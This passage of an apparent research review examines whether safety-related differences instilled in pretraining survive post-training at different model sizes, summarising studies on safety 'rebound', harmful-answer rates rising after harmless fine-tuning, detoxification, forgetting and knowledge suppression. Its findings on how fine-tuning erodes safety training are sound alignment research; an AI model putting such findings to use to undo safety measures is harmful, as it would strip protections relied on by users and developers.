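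Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model moves more easily. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss anyway. The results also show no clear effect of size. The difference between the two directions was larger in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter one in only four of nine comparisons.

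The rebound experiment used two tasks. In one, models continued film reviews, and a classifier measured how often the result was positive. In the other, they answered questions, and a separate model scored the safety of the answers. Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (positive reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones.

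Models trained on more good examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. In each case the score fell steeply at first and then more slowly. Ji and colleagues think this is because the pull back towards pretrained behaviour is strongest when a model is far from it, and the fall slows once the model is close. This explains why the heavily trained models' scores fell faster, but not why they ended lower. If every model returned to the same pretrained behaviour, their final scores should have been the same.

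### Does rebound grow with size?

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. On both tasks, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same trend appeared on film reviews when the researchers used DPO for the second stage, and when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews before positive ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, but that test did not establish that the rebound is stronger at this size.

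The second stage trained the models directly on unsafe answers, so the larger models may have become unsafe faster because they learned the new examples faster, not because they were reverting to earlier behavior. Larger models often need fewer examples to learn a task, which would also explain why the trend held when the researchers reversed the order. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety, such as solutions to arithmetic problems, would be a better test, since a model can't learn to give unsafe answers by imitating that data.

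The amount of pretraining could also contribute. Ji and colleagues found more rebound in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had trained on 3 trillion tokens than in earlier ones that had trained on 2 trillion. Any difference in pretraining between the Qwen models would therefore be hard to separate from the effect of size. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that the TinyLlama trend may instead occur because longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to any later training, whichever direction it pushes them in.

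Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that elasticity increases with model size, but in their limitations section they leave a quantitative analysis of whether it does to future work. They also say that cost prevented them from checking elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a partial return towards pretraining after harmless training, though it did not compare model sizes. The researchers measured the gradient of each of 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which indicates how strongly the example would change the model's parameters. They then fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with mid-sized gradients or 3,000 chosen at random.

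Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on examples with large gradients raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples with moderate gradients raised it only to 5.8%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with large gradients and to 4.9% with moderate ones. In both models, the examples with large gradients also left the predictions closer to the base model's and further from the original assistant's. The return to the base model was incomplete, however, as the Llama model's KL divergence was still much lower from the assistant (0.14) than from the base model (0.51).

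Bach and colleagues report that most of the damaging examples were tasks with short answers, whereas the assistants normally gave long replies. The novelty of the data may therefore matter more than its subject. The contrast between Maini and colleagues' results and those of Tice and colleagues also suggested this.

### From faster reversion to a lasting difference

Even if larger models revert faster, safety differences from pretraining don't necessarily last better in them. An invented example with two pairs of models shows why. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers for the standard model, then for the safety-pretrained one.

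| Invented pair | Before post-training | After post-training | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% and 20% | 8% and 4% | 12% and 6% |
| Larger | 40% and 20% | 2% and 1% | 30% and 15% |

After further training, the larger pair's gap returns to 15 points, or 75% of the original, while the smaller pair's returns to 6 points, or 30%. But before that training, the larger pair's gap was 1 point and the smaller pair's was 4, so a company that released the models at that stage would find that the larger ones had converged more. The larger pair's greater reversion is evidence that post-training masks differences in larger models, not that the differences stay visible.

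Resistance is more directly relevant to visible differences, because if post-training moved larger models less, more of the gap should remain afterward. But Ji and colleagues found no clear trend in resistance with model size.

The theory also predicts that models return to whatever made up most of their training, which is awkward for safety pretraining because safety documents are often a small part of it. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI made up only about 1% of the training text, roughly as many tokens as the instruction-tuning conversations. If the theory is right, further training should weaken the effects of both about equally and return the model mainly to what it learned from ordinary web text, which the standard model was also trained on. Maini and colleagues changed a much larger part of their pretraining text, so the theory gives more reason to expect their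 gap to return, as it did.

### Cleaning toxic models up to 530 billion parameters

In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues tested directly whether larger models resist a change in behaviour. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, they fine-tuned five models, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, on text chosen to be free of toxic language. All five had been pretrained on the same collection of English text.

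The researchers gave each model about 100,000 sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of each. They counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic according to Perspective API. Before any cleaning, the rate was between 57% and 59% at every model size, so they concluded that toxicity came from the data rather than the number of parameters.

The experiments used two kinds of clean text: the least toxic 2% of a web collection, and text that the model had generated itself, with the more toxic half removed.

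| Parameters | Before | After clean web text | After the model's own clean text | Reduction with own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 27 points |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 22 points |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 22 points |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 21 points |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 16 points |

Both methods worked less well as models grew. Converting the rates to odds gives the same result. Training on the model's own clean text cut the odds of a toxic continuation by a factor of 3.1 in the smallest model and 1.9 in the largest. Human raters judged continuations from 19 versions of the models, and their ratings also showed that the larger models were harder to detoxify.

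More training narrowed the difference. Doubling the amount of self-generated text lowered the largest model's rate from 43% to 41%. Training on the original text for five passes instead of three lowered it to 39%, but average accuracy on nine standard tasks fell 5.8 points below the original model's, compared with 2.0 points after three passes. Larger models may therefore need more post-training to reach the same result, which their developers can choose to do.

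Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with instruction tuning removing more of a planted brand preference from larger models. However, Wang and colleagues trained directly against toxicity, while Graf and colleagues' tuning data never mentioned the companies. Wang and colleagues also tested models that continued text, without turning them into assistants. A larger model might resist a change to its ordinary writing but still readily adopt a new way of behaving in conversation.

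The experiment also did not include a second set of models pretrained on clean data, so we cannot calculate retention from it. If such models had stayed free of toxicity at every size, the gap left after cleaning would have been 30 points for the smallest pair and 43 for the largest. But the clean models might also have changed during fine-tuning, as Li, Chen and colleagues' models did when DPO reversed which one was more toxic.

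### How much larger models forget

Research on forgetting gives more consistent evidence that larger models retain more of their pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) studied five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, pretrained on web text. The researchers fine-tuned the models on text from twelve sources, such as scientific papers, emails and legal documents, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting its original web text. They did 1,500 fine-tuning runs, varying the amount of new text and the share of pretraining text mixed into it.

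A single formula fits the results well:

loss after = loss before + *A* × *D*^β ÷ [(1 + *Bp*) × *N*]^α + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and *p* is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers estimated the other values separately for each source. Because *N* is in the denominator, larger models forget less.

For training on 30 million tokens of scientific papers with no old text mixed in, the formula gives an increase in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. Each figure includes a constant *E* of about 0.06, which does not shrink with model size. The researchers attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate. Without this constant, the smallest model forgets about 13 times as much as the largest. Across the twelve sources, this factor ranges from about 3 to 16. The researchers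 also report that small models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress.

The two largest models were also fine-tuned at about a third of the learning rate used for the other three, because Bethune and colleagues set each model's rate at one thirtieth of its peak rate in pretraining. The lower rate probably reduced forgetting in the largest models, but it does not seem to explain the whole trend. A formula fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared one learning rate, predicted the loss of the two largest with an average error of 0.83%. Graf and colleagues used one learning rate for all five of their model sizes and found less retention in larger models, so the choice of learning rates may partly explain why the two experiments had different results.

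Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced forgetting. According to the formula for fine-tuning on scientific papers, a model with 1% pretraining text in its data forgets about as much as a model six times its size with none. Developers could try to preserve the effect of safety pretraining in the same way, by including some of the safety text in post-training. Bethune and colleagues measured only how well models predict ordinary web text, so their results don't show whether this would preserve behaviour.

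*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares released models that had ordinary post-training with their base models on the same multiple-choice questions. It counts a question as forgotten if only the base model answered it correctly. Average accuracy can hide such losses when a model gains as many correct answers as it loses.

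Some apparent forgetting is a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. For questions with *c* options, the researchers estimate this share as

chance forgetting = [(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*c* − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, for example, chance would account for 5.3% of the questions. The table shows forgetting after instruction tuning in two families of Qwen2.5 models, one for general use and one for programming. The figures in brackets divide it by the share of questions the base model knew, also adjusted for guessing.

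| Parameters | General models | Programming models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.5% (17%) | 13.0% (27%) |
| 7 billion | 8.2% (14%) | 10.9% (19%) |
| 14 billion | 8.0% (11%) | 8.9% (13%) |
| 32 billion | 6.7% (9%) | 8.4% (12%) |

Larger models knew more and forgot a smaller share of it, but this trend did not hold for every subject. In the general models, forgetting rose from 11.7% at 3 billion parameters to 15.2% at 32 billion on tests about sports and films, and from 6.8% to 15.3% on a mixed group of general knowledge tests. Harmon and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which forgetting increased between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

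They caution that a model may still contain an answer it seems to have forgotten, because fine-tuning can make knowledge harder to bring out without removing it. For example, some models trained for programming put the answer to an ordinary question inside a block of code, where the scoring program couldn't find it. Such an apparent loss would be another example of a masked difference, in this case a difference in knowledge.

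The researchers left safety tests out of every comparison that involved a base model, so the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models does not measure safety. They did this because a base model needs a few worked examples to learn the format of a test, and on a safety test those examples would also show it how to behave.

They did include safety and truthfulness when they compared assistants before and after a small amount of additional training in reasoning. After this training, 7.5% of answers went from right to wrong at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 4.5% at 32 billion. Another 9.4%, 7.4% and 5.2% went from wrong to right. Larger assistants therefore changed fewer answers in both directions, but what they retained came mostly from post-training. If this pattern holds generally, a safety difference that survived the main stages of post-training would be more stable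 afterwards in a larger model.

### Suppression during pretraining

Unlike the forgetting experiments, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares models with deliberately different pretraining, at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. It studies how to keep a model from learning dangerous subjects even if someone later fine-tunes it on them, using medicine as a harmless substitute.

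They removed the most medical 20% of the pretraining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which changes the parameters to make those documents harder to predict, the reverse of normal training. They compared the result with a model trained on the filtered text without gradient ascent, and with one to which they applied RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining by scrambling the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject.

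They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. The table gives the number of tokens this took. The last column is the figure for suppression divided by the length of pretraining, which was about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression | Suppression, share of pretraining |
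|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

Undoing the suppression took more than five times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. In the largest model, it also took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone.

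Only the effect of suppression became harder to undo as models grew. The effect of filtering, which is much closer to what developers of safety-pretrained models usually do, became slightly easier to undo. The larger models were also pretrained for longer, which gave suppression more time to act and could explain part of the increase. Relative to the length of pretraining, the effect of suppression didn't become more durable.

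Every model recovered its medical predictions during the tests, and even 2.09 million tokens is very little fine-tuning compared with the billions used in post-training, although few of those would be about medicine. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with a single seed. They also used weaker suppression in the largest model, at three times the ordinary learning rate instead of five, to keep its general abilities comparable with the other sizes. If anything, this probably made the suppression easier to undo.

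Their experiment gives unusually direct evidence that two models can perform alike but differ internally. At 521 million parameters, RMU damaged performance on medical questions slightly more than suppression did, so it would have seemed the more effective method if those questions were the only test. But undoing RMU's damage took a tenth as much fine-tuning as undoing suppression's. In another comparison, at 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi changed how the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, stored its records. This raised the increase in loss on medical papers from 0.47 to 10.99, but undoing the damage took no more fine-tuning than before.

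Suppression was more durable when it began later in pretraining. At 521 million parameters, undoing suppression took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone when the suppression began at the start of pretraining, and 16.0 times as much when it began 60% of the way through. The two smaller sizes tested showed the same pattern. In Tice and colleagues' work, by contrast, late documents had less durable effects, which is another reason not to assume that a result about suppressed knowledge applies to a safer disposition.

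### Keeping knowledge and keeping a disposition

A model's knowledge is what it can produce, and its disposition is which of those things it tends to produce. A standard model and a safety-pretrained one may both be able to write a threatening letter and a polite refusal, but they differ in how likely they are to write each in response to a particular request.

Post-training affects a model's factual knowledge differently from its decisions to refuse or help. Few post-training conversations contradict facts such as the date of a battle, so a model forgets such facts mainly as a side effect of learning other things. Safety training, however, includes thousands of examples of when to refuse and when to help. A model with plenty of capacity can learn from these examples to choose differently while keeping all of its facts. In the Dispatch experiment, for instance, the largest model could still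 describe the charter after fine-tuning had mostly stopped it from following the rules.

Bethune and colleagues suggest that capacity is also why larger models forget less. A small model has to divide its parameters between old and new tasks, while a large one can learn the new task and keep most of its old knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi similarly suggest that, under suppression without filtering, a larger model might have enough room both to learn medicine from ordinary text and to satisfy the training that opposes it.

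If the same applies to dispositions, larger models would have more capacity to learn a separate way of behaving in chat, which may be one reason the brand preference fades. After training to refuse harmful requests, two large models could behave alike in conversation but keep different underlying tendencies. Two small models might have to overwrite their old tendencies to learn the same rule. They might also learn it less well, leaving more of the original difference visible.

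Fine-tuning that weakened the rule would then expose more of the old difference in large models than in small ones. So larger models could forget less and rebound faster even if retention falls as model size increases, as it did in Graf and colleagues' five models.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Harmless fine-tuning restored the gap at 1.7 billion parameters but changed little at 6.9 billion. The explanation predicts the reverse, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to refute it. A direct test would fine-tune safety-pretrained and standard assistants of several sizes on the same unfamiliar, harmless data, and measure the gap both in conversation and in plain text.
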